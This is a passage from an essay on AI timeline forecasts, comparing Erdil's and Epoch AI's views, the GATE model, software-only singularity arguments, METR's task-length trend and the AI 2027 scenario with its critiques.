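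Past claims about what AI can't do have also proved wrong, as Erdil himself argues in an article for Epoch AI. In 2013, the researchers Frey and Osborne assumed that automation would require programmers to plan for every contingency, but systems that learn from raw data soon made that assumption obsolete. Erdil recalls in the Future of Life Institute interview that many people in 2015 considered language processing nearly intractable. He thinks AI can acquire agency and long-term planning, but that both will take a while.

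How long this takes depends heavily on how one extends the trend. The Center for AI Safety describes the best score on its freelance index as doubling every three months, and suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. But a percentage can't keep doubling, as Welingelichte Kringen observes, and from 41% it can double only once more. The failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in a little over a year. If it keeps falling at the same proportional rate, AI would take about five more years to reach a 95% success rate. If the odds of success keep growing at the same proportional rate instead, which fits the S-shaped curves that many benchmarks follow, it would take about one year.

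### A barrier or a lag?

For self-contained projects, the evidence points strongly to a lag rather than a lasting barrier. With a lasting barrier, scores would stop rising while models improved in other ways, but scores on the Remote Labor Index have kept rising. The slower of those two estimates, five years, is still much less than Erdil's 20.

The question is more open for whole jobs, because the tests that come closest to measuring them are new and small. Erdil said in early 2025 that he would change his mind if he saw a clear trend he could extrapolate in agency, long contexts, planning and physical skill, or a breakthrough in robotics, which he didn't expect before the end of 2030. Such a trend now exists for the kind of agency that a freelance project requires, but not yet for work that depends on months of shared context. Still, AI has gone from failing every task at Epoch to meeting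 two-thirds of the criteria, which is a promising start.

The skills in dispute will probably arrive later than benchmark scores suggest, and the delay is more likely to be years than decades. The delay could be longer than that if practice material for context-heavy jobs is slow to produce. A developer can simulate a codebase or an inbox at high speed, but it may take a year to find out whether a sales strategy worked or whether appointing a new manager was a mistake.

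## Could AI research speed itself up before the wider economy is automated?

AI research is a remote job too, and AI developers know it better than any other job. If AI systems mastered it well before most office work, they could improve their own software, and they might gain the skills that office jobs need much sooner than the trend suggests. In the extreme case, called a software-only singularity, better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which improve the software further, and progress keeps accelerating without matching growth in hardware.

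According to Erdil, popular arguments for timelines much shorter than ten years depend on this kind of speed-up. He gives it about a 10% chance.

### A loop on fixed chips

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the simplest model of the loop. It has the same form as GATE's software equation, and in GATE's notation it is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

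As before, S is software efficiency, φ reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ reflects how much extra effort helps. R now measures research work instead of dollars.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. When S doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too, and the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − φ). Economists call the ratio λ/φ the returns to research effort, or r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than φ, and slows down if r is below 1. Ajeya Cotra calls the first outcome "foom" and the second "fizzle".

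Before adjusting for the price of labour, GATE's developers used a λ of 0.4 and a φ of 0.32, which makes r 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by only 6%. If the first doubling took a month, a thousandfold improvement would take eight months, and in theory efficiency would become infinite after about 18 months. With an r of 0.83, the estimate for computer chess, a thousandfold improvement would take 13 months. The two cases differ enormously in the long run, but progress in either would be far faster than it has been so far. The loop's starting speed therefore matters at least as much as r.

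That speed depends on how many automated researchers the chips can run. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers. Progress would then be much faster than today, even if it did not keep accelerating.

The speed-up could also continue for a long time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains would remain once AI had taken over AI research. By default, GATE allows only four, counted from the start of 2025, which rules out an explosion of that size whatever the value of r.

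### Returns in other kinds of software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared the pace of improvement in five kinds of software with the research effort behind it. Epoch AI summarises the results as a return of about 1.25, but they vary widely.

| Software | Period | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
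| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Of these 90% intervals, only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Estimates for the whole US economy are around 0.25 to 0.32, so software research does seem to have unusually high returns.

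The Stockfish project records how much each new version improves, and its testing platform logs how many tests volunteers' computers run each day. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests as their measure of effort. For each of the other four areas, they had only an average rate of improvement over many years, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

Those four estimates may be too high. Simply dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort gives 2.4 for chess, nearly three times the result of the more careful method. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the published estimates are almost identical to the results of simple division, because the researchers had too little data to correct them much. The measures also don't quite fit the loop, which depends on how much compute it takes to run AI researchers. The vision figure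 is based on the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning figure on how many examples a system needs.

So r could easily be above or below 1. In a later Epoch AI article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett conclude that a software-only singularity might be about as likely as not if research required only thinking.

### When experiments run short

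AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Josh You's estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If the number of chips stayed the same, a hundred times as many researchers would have to share them.

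Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this limit to the model. Whether AI research can speed itself up then depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. If it is above 1, researchers can get by with fewer experiments by designing them more carefully, but if it is below 1, extra thinking soon becomes almost useless without more chips.

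The table shows how much total research effort rises if the number of researchers grows while compute for experiments stays fixed. The two inputs are assumed to count equally at the start. The last column gives the condition for lasting acceleration.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers | Progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 2.4 | × 3.7 | × 5.0 | Ideas get easier to find |
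| 1 | × 3.2 | × 10 | No limit | r is above 2 |
| 2.58 | × 4.6 | × 35 | No limit | r is above 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.7, even an infinite number of AI researchers would raise research effort only fivefold. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each discovery made the next one easier. In that case, human researchers could have caused the same acceleration without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

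The estimated return of 1.25 therefore leads to a singularity only in the bottom row. A singularity in the middle row would require r to be above 2, or experiments to count for less than 20% of research instead of half. Experiments may well count for more than half. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts their weight at about two-thirds, which cuts the effective return to a third of its value, below 1.

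Large accelerations are hard in this model even without a strict limit. If λ is 0.4, a tenfold acceleration requires about 316 times as much research effort. That would take nearly 1,000 times as many researchers in the bottom row and 100,000 times as many in the middle row, and in the top row no number would be enough. That λ comes from chess data, which may be a poor guide to AI. But even if λ were 1, the top row would allow only a fivefold acceleration.

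### Opposite answers from the same companies

The 0.7 in the table is economists' estimate of how easily machinery and labour replace each other in American factories. Erdil and Barnett use it because they knew of no good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to produce one from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies increased research compute per employee so much that compute took up a growing share of their spending. This suggests companies can readily replace thinking with computation, and gives the elasticity of 2.58.

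The second version counts experiments near the size of the latest models instead of raw compute. Those experiments became more expensive as the latest models grew, yet companies spent a rising share of their money on them, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments.

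Which version is right matters more than any other detail of the debate, and 27 yearly observations can't settle it. Whitfill and Wu note one sign that favours the second. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. However, they had no real data on research compute for most years and assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't affect the elasticity as long as it stays constant. If it changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because they calculated it as if a company could run the same number of large experiments every year.

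Both estimates also leave out two ways AI researchers might differ from extra employees. Better software could reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for thinking. If each doubling of efficiency let a company run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, neither input would limit the other, and r above 1 would again be enough. This works only if small or medium experiments remain informative. If researchers must always test ideas on models as large as the latest ones, and those models grow enough to use up every efficiency gain, the number of experiments won't rise.

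AI systems that do research might also be faster or more perceptive than any person. Companies have never been able to hire people who think 50 times faster, so past hiring is weak evidence of how much compute such workers would save. A brilliant researcher can sometimes see from a small test what others would learn only from a large one. Still, the best-known advances in AI needed someone to run the experiment, and confidence that an idea will work can rarely replace testing it.

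### Why Erdil expects a fizzle

One of Erdil's three reasons for doubting a software-only singularity is that AI research depends on experiments and data. In support, he and Barnett point out that, among the kinds of software they studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each at a rate of about three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though it doesn't show that thinking can't replace them. They also observe that programmers have been automating parts of research for decades, with software libraries and lately AI coding tools, without any explosion of discoveries.

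Another reason is that a researcher's job is broad. Erdil thinks it is about as messy as other remote work, so AI shouldn't be able to take it over much earlier. In their article for Epoch AI, he and Barnett went through 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. But this is weak evidence about AI research, because medical scientists, unlike AI researchers, handle tissue samples and toxic chemicals.

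AI could also speed up research before it can do the whole job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: each chip does more research, and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks. The tasks are complements in this model, so cheap AI labour can't fully make up for a shortage of people on the remaining ones. If Erdil is right about how broad the job is, the share that only people can do should shrink slowly.

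Third, he thinks most important algorithmic advances work only at large scale. Some evidence supports him. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to improvements of about 98-fold and eightfold. If companies stopped building larger models, they might lose much of what has looked like software progress.

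This reason also counts against GATE, in which S multiplies the value of every chip by the same factor, whether the chip is part of a huge training run or runs a single digital worker. If Erdil is right, no single factor applies to both uses. The mistake probably does less harm in GATE than in a software-only scenario, because GATE's planner keeps enlarging its training runs, and the new algorithms work in those larger runs. It does affect the estimated date of automation if efficiency gains in training don't reduce the compute needed to run the finished systems by the same factor.

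### What the 10% covers

Erdil gives a 10% chance that, within ten years of April 2025, algorithmic progress in AI becomes ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubles.

Ten times faster is a very demanding standard. Published estimates of recent algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, depending on how much of the development process they include. Three months at ten times the usual speed would produce two and a half years of progress, or a 16-fold to 316-fold improvement. The limit on compute is easier to meet. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, so growth over a few months would stay within the limit.

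Erdil's 10% estimate doesn't cover slower accelerations, even though they could change the date of automation a lot. If algorithmic progress tripled in speed for two years, it would deliver six years' worth of improvement. Someone could therefore accept his estimate and still expect an acceleration large enough to move his 20-year median.

He also calls his reasons "not very strong" and says that a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if they failed. His overall estimate of 10% therefore implies about a 20% chance that they fail. Individually weak reasons can support that estimate because only one of them has to be right. If the three were independent, each could have a 58% chance of being wrong, and the chance of all three being wrong would still be only 20%. But they aren't really independent, because evidence that small experiments are very informative should reduce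 confidence in both the second and the third.

### Reinvesting the output of ordinary work

Erdil considers a broader economic explosion quite plausible. He and Barnett call it a "general automation explosion". In their account, AI first spreads through ordinary jobs, and the larger economy then pays for more chips, factories and power stations, which allow more automation. Companies also learn by doing, and technology improves more through the activity of the whole economy than through the work of research departments.

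They first argue that little of past growth came from formal research. Output per hour of work in the US rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Research by private companies contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and public research perhaps another 0.2, so research explains only around a fifth of the total. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. American companies' spending is consistent with this, at roughly $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on research.

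According to Epoch AI, the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A 1% increase in all labour raises output by around 0.6%, probably five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Even economists who attribute all productivity growth to research estimate that its effect is only half that of labour. Erdil and Barnett agree that AI used only for research would be highly valuable and could add a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they think the same AI would earn more in other work.

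Research's small contribution to past growth is good evidence about where the money will come from, but weaker evidence about what happens first. Research may have contributed little because good researchers are scarce, and AI would remove that scarcity. The figures also describe research in general, whereas AI research improves the AI that does the research.

Critics have offered several reasons why AI developers might automate their own research early. Developers' researchers are extremely well paid, so replacing them justifies expensive computation. Erdil accepts a version of this point, saying that companies would use scarce chips to replace their most productive workers first. Failure also matters less in research than in surgery or accounting, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Few laws require a human to do research, and developers already have detailed records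 of how their own staff work.

Some critics add that economic value is the wrong measure. A government might care more about faster progress in AI, chip design or cyber defence than about cheaper bookkeeping, even if cheaper bookkeeping added more to economic output. Barnett and Erdil could still be right about the economy if these critics are correct.

The date of full remote automation depends more on which acceleration comes first than on which is more valuable. An acceleration inside AI companies could make that date much earlier, because it would happen before the general explosion, which begins only after AI has automated a large part of the economy and so can't bring the date forward much.

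A third possibility is that AI companies finance their own acceleration long before the whole economy changes. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an improved model brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which lead to a better model. They consider it obvious that this is already happening at individual companies. Unlike a software-only singularity, this process needs more hardware, but it could happen before broad automation, so Erdil's choice between the two explosions seems too strict.

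### How strong was the loop in 2026?

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for how capable a model is. Progress would keep accelerating without additional people or chips if

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

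The last factor is the best measured. Past results from scaling up models suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They calculate that each point must then raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual increase since coding agents appeared is 9%.

A doubling of algorithmic efficiency has been making research about 47% more productive, but a self-sustaining acceleration would require an increase of about 88%. The gap is substantial but not enormous, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the effect has been growing. They don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

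The threshold depends on the return to research, and their model counts experiments as well as people as research inputs. Their 15% corresponds to a return slightly above 1. The threshold would be about 12% with a return of 1.25, and about 19% with the chess estimate of 0.83. The estimated 9% is below all three thresholds, though it would be enough if the return were 1.7.

Most of the evidence behind the 9% is self-reported:

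| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in productivity from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers, in a METR survey |
| Gain in productivity from using AI | About 4 times | Anthropic, with Claude Mythos Preview |
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times | Anthropic's Favaro and Clark |

Engineers who merge eight times as much code aren't necessarily making eight times as many discoveries, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Even if every researcher really became four times as productive, progress would speed up by only 27% if the elasticity is 0.7, and by 40% if it is 2.58, under the assumptions of the earlier table with a λ of 0.4. The way staff at AI companies work could therefore change dramatically while the pace of progress changed only modestly.

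Another calculation in the same paper is less favourable. It estimates how strongly research responds to AI capability by multiplying the value of one index point, measured in extra AI researchers, by the share of research spending that goes on running them. Estimates from 2023 imply that a point is worth 15 to 30% more AI researchers. Companies would therefore have to spend 30 to 60% of their research budgets on running AI researchers to produce the 9% effect, and 50 to 100% to reach the 15% threshold. No public data show the actual share, but it is probably well below that if most research compute still goes to experiments. If so, either the 9% is too high or the 2023 estimates understate the value of a more capable model, which is quite possible given how much agents have changed since.

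Direct tests of AI systems as researchers have had similarly mixed results. Developers' own reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show that the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making code run faster, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found AI systems had weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

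If AI is much better at some parts of research than others, it may speed up research only briefly. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total cost falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process barely reduce it. AI can easily check its work when it speeds up existing code, but it can't cheaply find out whether a new model design will work at full scale.

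A spurt, or even a real explosion, could also remain narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from those that matter in the wider economy. AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms while a lack of suitable data held back the abilities that the wider economy needs. Remote workers would then keep many of their jobs for some time after AI research had accelerated. This makes the software-only singularity a less certain route to early automation than its supporters often assume.

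AI companies could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on running AI researchers, or by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing the results, though that experiment would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both.

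## Why do scenario forecasts such as AI 2027 give earlier dates?

AI 2027 gives early dates mainly because its forecasters expect AI to take over AI research first and most other work soon afterwards. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI that can do all its coding by early 2027. That AI speeds up OpenBrain's research, and about a year later the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The model behind the scenario extends the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete until AI can replace the company's programmers.

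The team chose 2027 before it built the timelines model, and the date reflected Kokotajlo's median in early 2024. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long projects, which developers had hardly begun to train it for, and that he knew of no benchmark whose trend would last much beyond 2027. The team built the model late, when moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland describes the model mainly as an explanation of their reasoning, so it is weaker evidence for the date than it may look.

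### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The trend comes from METR, which gives AI systems a collection of mostly software tasks and records or estimates how long skilled people take to do each one. AI systems complete nearly all the tasks that take people less than a minute and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each system's results to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, the 50% horizon was about an hour and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

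A time horizon measures how long the work takes people, and the AI system may finish much faster. The measure does not reflect how many people could do the work. If only one person in 10,000 can do a job in an hour, and an AI system succeeds at it 30% of the time, the system's 50% horizon on such jobs is still below an hour.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
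| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | At least 16 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row is close to the limit of what the test can measure. Lifland calls the task collection basically saturated and isn't sure that anyone will extend it.

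### From task length to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic define the superhuman coder quite strictly. Using 5% of its computing budget, an AI company must be able to run 30 agents for every human research engineer, and each agent must finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer needs. Together, the agents would do 900 times as much coding as the human engineers would if they were all as good as the best one.

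The two forecasters' central estimates of the time horizon this requires were six weeks of work (Jurkovic) and 10 years (Lifland). Lifland's figure is high partly because METR's tasks and human comparisons set an easier standard than real work in an AI company. The forecast puts the requirement at about six months if the tasks are real ones and the best people set the times.

AI 2027 started from the 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months. At about 2,000 working hours a year, reaching six weeks takes 10 doublings and reaching 10 years takes a little over 16. The forecast gave a 40 to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. The table shows when the horizon reaches each threshold, counting from March 2025 and excluding any speed-up from AI helping with research.

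| Doubling time | Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 10% shorter with each doubling | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Stays at 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Gets 10% longer with each doubling | February 2031 | March 2039 |

The forecast then adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they sell. Both forecasters' medians were 2027 with the research speed-up included.

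So far, the time horizon has grown faster than AI 2027 assumed. METR's 50% figure rose about twelvefold in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 3.3 months. Even the accelerating version in the table would have given only an eightfold rise by then. A year of data on a slightly different measure doesn't settle much, but it counts against predictions that the trend would fade in 2025. The larger problem is that the thresholds are far beyond what METR can measure. Six weeks of work is four doublings above the 16-hour limit and 10 years is ten, and the stricter 80% standard widens the gap further.

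### Adding up the gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic used a second model with two stages. AI first matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR, and then crosses a series of gaps between that test and real work. An S-shaped curve through past RE-Bench scores suggested that AI would reach the first stage's target in 2026. The forecasters treated this as a guide and entered their own ranges for the date. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

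The next table gives their median estimates for each gap, and those of FutureSearch's forecasters, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| What AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
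| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Doing all this much faster and more cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to roughly 43, 33 and 75 months, though these sums are only a rough guide to each forecaster's total because every estimate has a long tail. Most of the difference comes from four rows: vague instructions, large codebases, speed and cost, and unknown problems. Vague instructions are also one of Erdil's main reasons for expecting slow progress, and Jurkovic allows three months for them. He and Lifland based their figures on how much worse AI does on RE-Bench when it can't make several attempts and keep the best one. That seems like weak evidence for such an important number, since RE-Bench has clear goals and automatic scoring.

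FutureSearch's overall forecast was later still. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, this was because its forecasters thought governments might intervene, a leading company might stumble, or companies might not make a superhuman coder their top priority. The published forecast assumes no government or voluntary slowdown, no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and no serious supply chain disruption.

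### What the critics found

The main technical criticism concerns the accelerating version of the trend. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total for any number of doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months at most

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, regardless of its starting value or the threshold the forecaster chooses. If the best AI system of March 2025 could do only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, AI would reach Lifland's threshold 44 months later with a constant doubling time, but only five months later in the accelerating version.

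The original model also treated the 10% as exact. Critics showed that a different accelerating curve fitted METR's early data about equally well but gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030. Because there were so few data points, the forecast date depended largely on the choice of curve.

In his AXRP interview, Lifland defends the idea of acceleration but not the number, which he says he chose because it seemed roughly reasonable. He argues that AI will eventually beat the best human at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must become infinite. He also thinks that someone who can complete a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many.

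Even if he's right, the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration should start, and a curve that becomes infinite in 2045 would fit it just as well. When the interviewer raised this, Lifland said the problem was unavoidable until people agree on a trend and how to extend it. He suggests checking whether success rates have begun to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, which should happen if AI is getting better at long projects in general. He says this doesn't seem to have happened yet.

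The other serious problems were in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. The forecast multiplies the pace of progress by a factor that grows as AI approaches the superhuman coder. For example, if the factor rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the forecasters meant it to be 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder. A coding mistake made it 3.06 instead, which made Lifland and Jurkovic's median about nine months too early.

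The model also contained a conceptual error. It assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast, which ignores diminishing returns to research. Lifland says correcting this is a large part of why his newer model gives later dates.

Lifland had already moved his model's medians back in May 2025, from 2027 to 2029 with the first method and from 2028 to 2030 with the second. He accepts many of the specific criticisms but disagrees that such modelling has little value. His position seems fair, as long as readers treat the result as organised judgement and not as a measurement. Erdil's 30% slowdown in revenue growth and GATE's training requirement have no firmer basis than Lifland's 10%.

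### From coder to superintelligence

AI 2027 uses a simpler calculation for what happens next. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next without AI's help, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the research. As Lifland recalls, getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher might take people three years. If the coder made research five times as fast, it would take about seven months. The calculation assumes that the company gets no additional chips.

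The AI Futures Project has since replaced this with a model that treats coding separately from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Lifland thinks unlimited coding labour might speed up research about fifteenfold before a shortage of experiments held it back. A very fast explosion would have to come from better taste, which gets more out of each experiment. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on two numbers, much like the returns to research in Epoch AI's model: how much research taste improves as software gets more efficient, and how much extra research the next gain in efficiency requires. Nobody outside the companies has published measurements of the first.

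Lifland's median estimate for the time between automated coding and superintelligence is now about two years, and he gives roughly a 20% chance that it will take more than ten. In the scenario it takes one year, which is faster than he expects.

### Three models side by side

| | GATE's default run | Erdil's essay | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | AI able to do every task in the economy | Full automation of remote work | Superhuman coder in one company, then superintelligence |
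| Trend extrapolated | None directly; a planner chooses how much to invest | Nvidia's revenue, with growth slowing | Length of coding tasks AI can do |
| Compute needed | 10^36.5 effective FLOP of training | About as much inference as the brains of the workers replaced | No fixed amount of training |
| Role of inference | Replaces some training and runs digital workers | Main limit on how much work AI can do | About four extra months to make the coder fast and cheap |
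| Research feedback | Through spending on research, with diminishing returns | Unlikely to be dramatic before broad automation | Main cause of the rapid progress after 2026 |
| Physical work | Needs compute but no robots | Outside the target | Robots build more robots from 2028 |
| Speed of adoption | Immediate | Included, because revenue counts only work that customers pay for | Irrelevant to the coder, which can stay inside the company |

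In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, a year before robots begin to multiply in AI 2027, so it isn't a slow forecast. GATE is later than AI 2027 only in its date for full automation, which falls between 2035 and 2040 and includes physical work. Erdil himself expects far less growth than GATE's default run. On the podcast with Barnett, he guessed that world output in 2030 would be about 5% higher than it would have been without AI, which means less than one percentage point of extra growth a year.

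On Lifland's view, the different targets explain little of the gap between Erdil and AI 2027. In spring 2025 his median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and his median for AI that was broadly better than humans was only about a year later. Switching to a target closer to Erdil's would therefore leave most of the 15 years between them. Erdil would say that the switch matters a great deal, because he doesn't expect a superhuman coder to bring the rest of remote work within reach so quickly. How much the choice of target matters therefore depends on whether one believes in the research speed-up.

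Adoption is easier to separate, since AI 2027 dates an ability inside one company and Erdil's $20 trillion threshold dates paid use.

They also disagree about what benchmarks show. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But it points out that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of useful work can expect rapid progress on them and still have long timelines. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, Erdil's company. Higher benchmark scores alone therefore won't resolve the disagreement.

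Lifland and Erdil both think that computing power will grow more slowly in the 2030s if AI hasn't transformed the economy by then, because nobody can keep raising investment at the present rate. If the transformation doesn't happen in the next several years, it could take a long time, which makes the forecasts on both sides look more uncertain. For this reason, Lifland gives about a 25% chance that even automated coding will arrive after roughly 2040, and Erdil considers the next five years the most likely five-year period for a transformation, despite his late median estimate.

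### Two colleagues with the same data

Barnett's timeline lies between these two, and his disagreement with Erdil helps show why timelines differ. Barnett's median estimate was that economic growth would exceed 5% a year in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil's was about 35 years, even though they worked at the same institute and had the same charts. They also agreed that most of AI's value would come from ordinary work rather than from a "country of geniuses", so Barnett's shorter timeline didn't depend on AI 2027's picture of brilliant automated researchers.

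Barnett mainly argued that AI had mastered one broad area after another: games such as Go and StarCraft in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only two to four areas were left, such as acting independently and controlling robots, AI might master them in 10 to 15 years.

Erdil replied that those three successes had taken about nine orders of magnitude more computing power. He expected only a little more than three orders by 2030, enough for perhaps one more area, and slower growth afterwards. If each area needs three orders of magnitude, then at GATE's trend of five orders per decade, two more areas would take 12 years and five more would take 30. Nobody knows how to count the missing abilities, and different counts could be enough to explain the gap between the two men's dates.

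Erdil suspected that the list would keep growing. Each time AI gained an ability that people had considered decisive, its economic effect stayed small and another weakness became visible. He described a puzzle in which one of 16 files contains a password and a model has to pay for each file it opens. The instructions say that if a file is empty, all the files with lower numbers are empty too. So the password must be in the last file, but reasoning models opened files at random.

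Barnett expected developers to fix problems like this within a few years. He pointed to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which AI went from little better than guessing to beating graduate students within about a year. He also thought that small economic effects so far proved little, because a worker needs many abilities at once, and an AI system with nine of ten might earn very little until it gets the tenth. This is a good objection to extrapolating revenue, and Erdil agreed that AI's past economic impact couldn't simply be projected forward.

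They also nearly agreed on the remedy. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of records showing AI carrying out plans would be enough to turn existing models into capable agents. Those records didn't exist, and he couldn't say how expensive they would be to make. Barnett suggested recording people at work and then using reinforcement learning, an approach Mechanize later proposed. He thought the crux was how well models transfer what they learn from one kind of task to another. Their ability to hold long, complex conversations had already surprised him, so he was inclined to expect more surprises.

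Erdil and Barnett also started from different estimates. Before he studied AI closely, Erdil would have guessed that economic growth of 30% a year was about 200 years away, while Barnett had thought it would come in the late twenty-first century. Barnett suggested that they might have changed their minds in the same way since then. If so, part of the gap between their views in 2025 came from their initial estimates rather than from evidence about AI.

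### How the dates moved in 2026

AI experts' timelines have shifted back and forth since AI 2027 came out. The podcast host Robert Wiblin made a video about why so many experts had lengthened their timelines over the previous year, but by the time he published it, opinion was already moving back toward shorter ones. He finds the newer evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it first looks, partly because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

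The AI Futures Project's new model, published around the end of 2025, also gave later dates. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complains that several newspapers overstated the delay because they compared the old most likely year with the new medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030.

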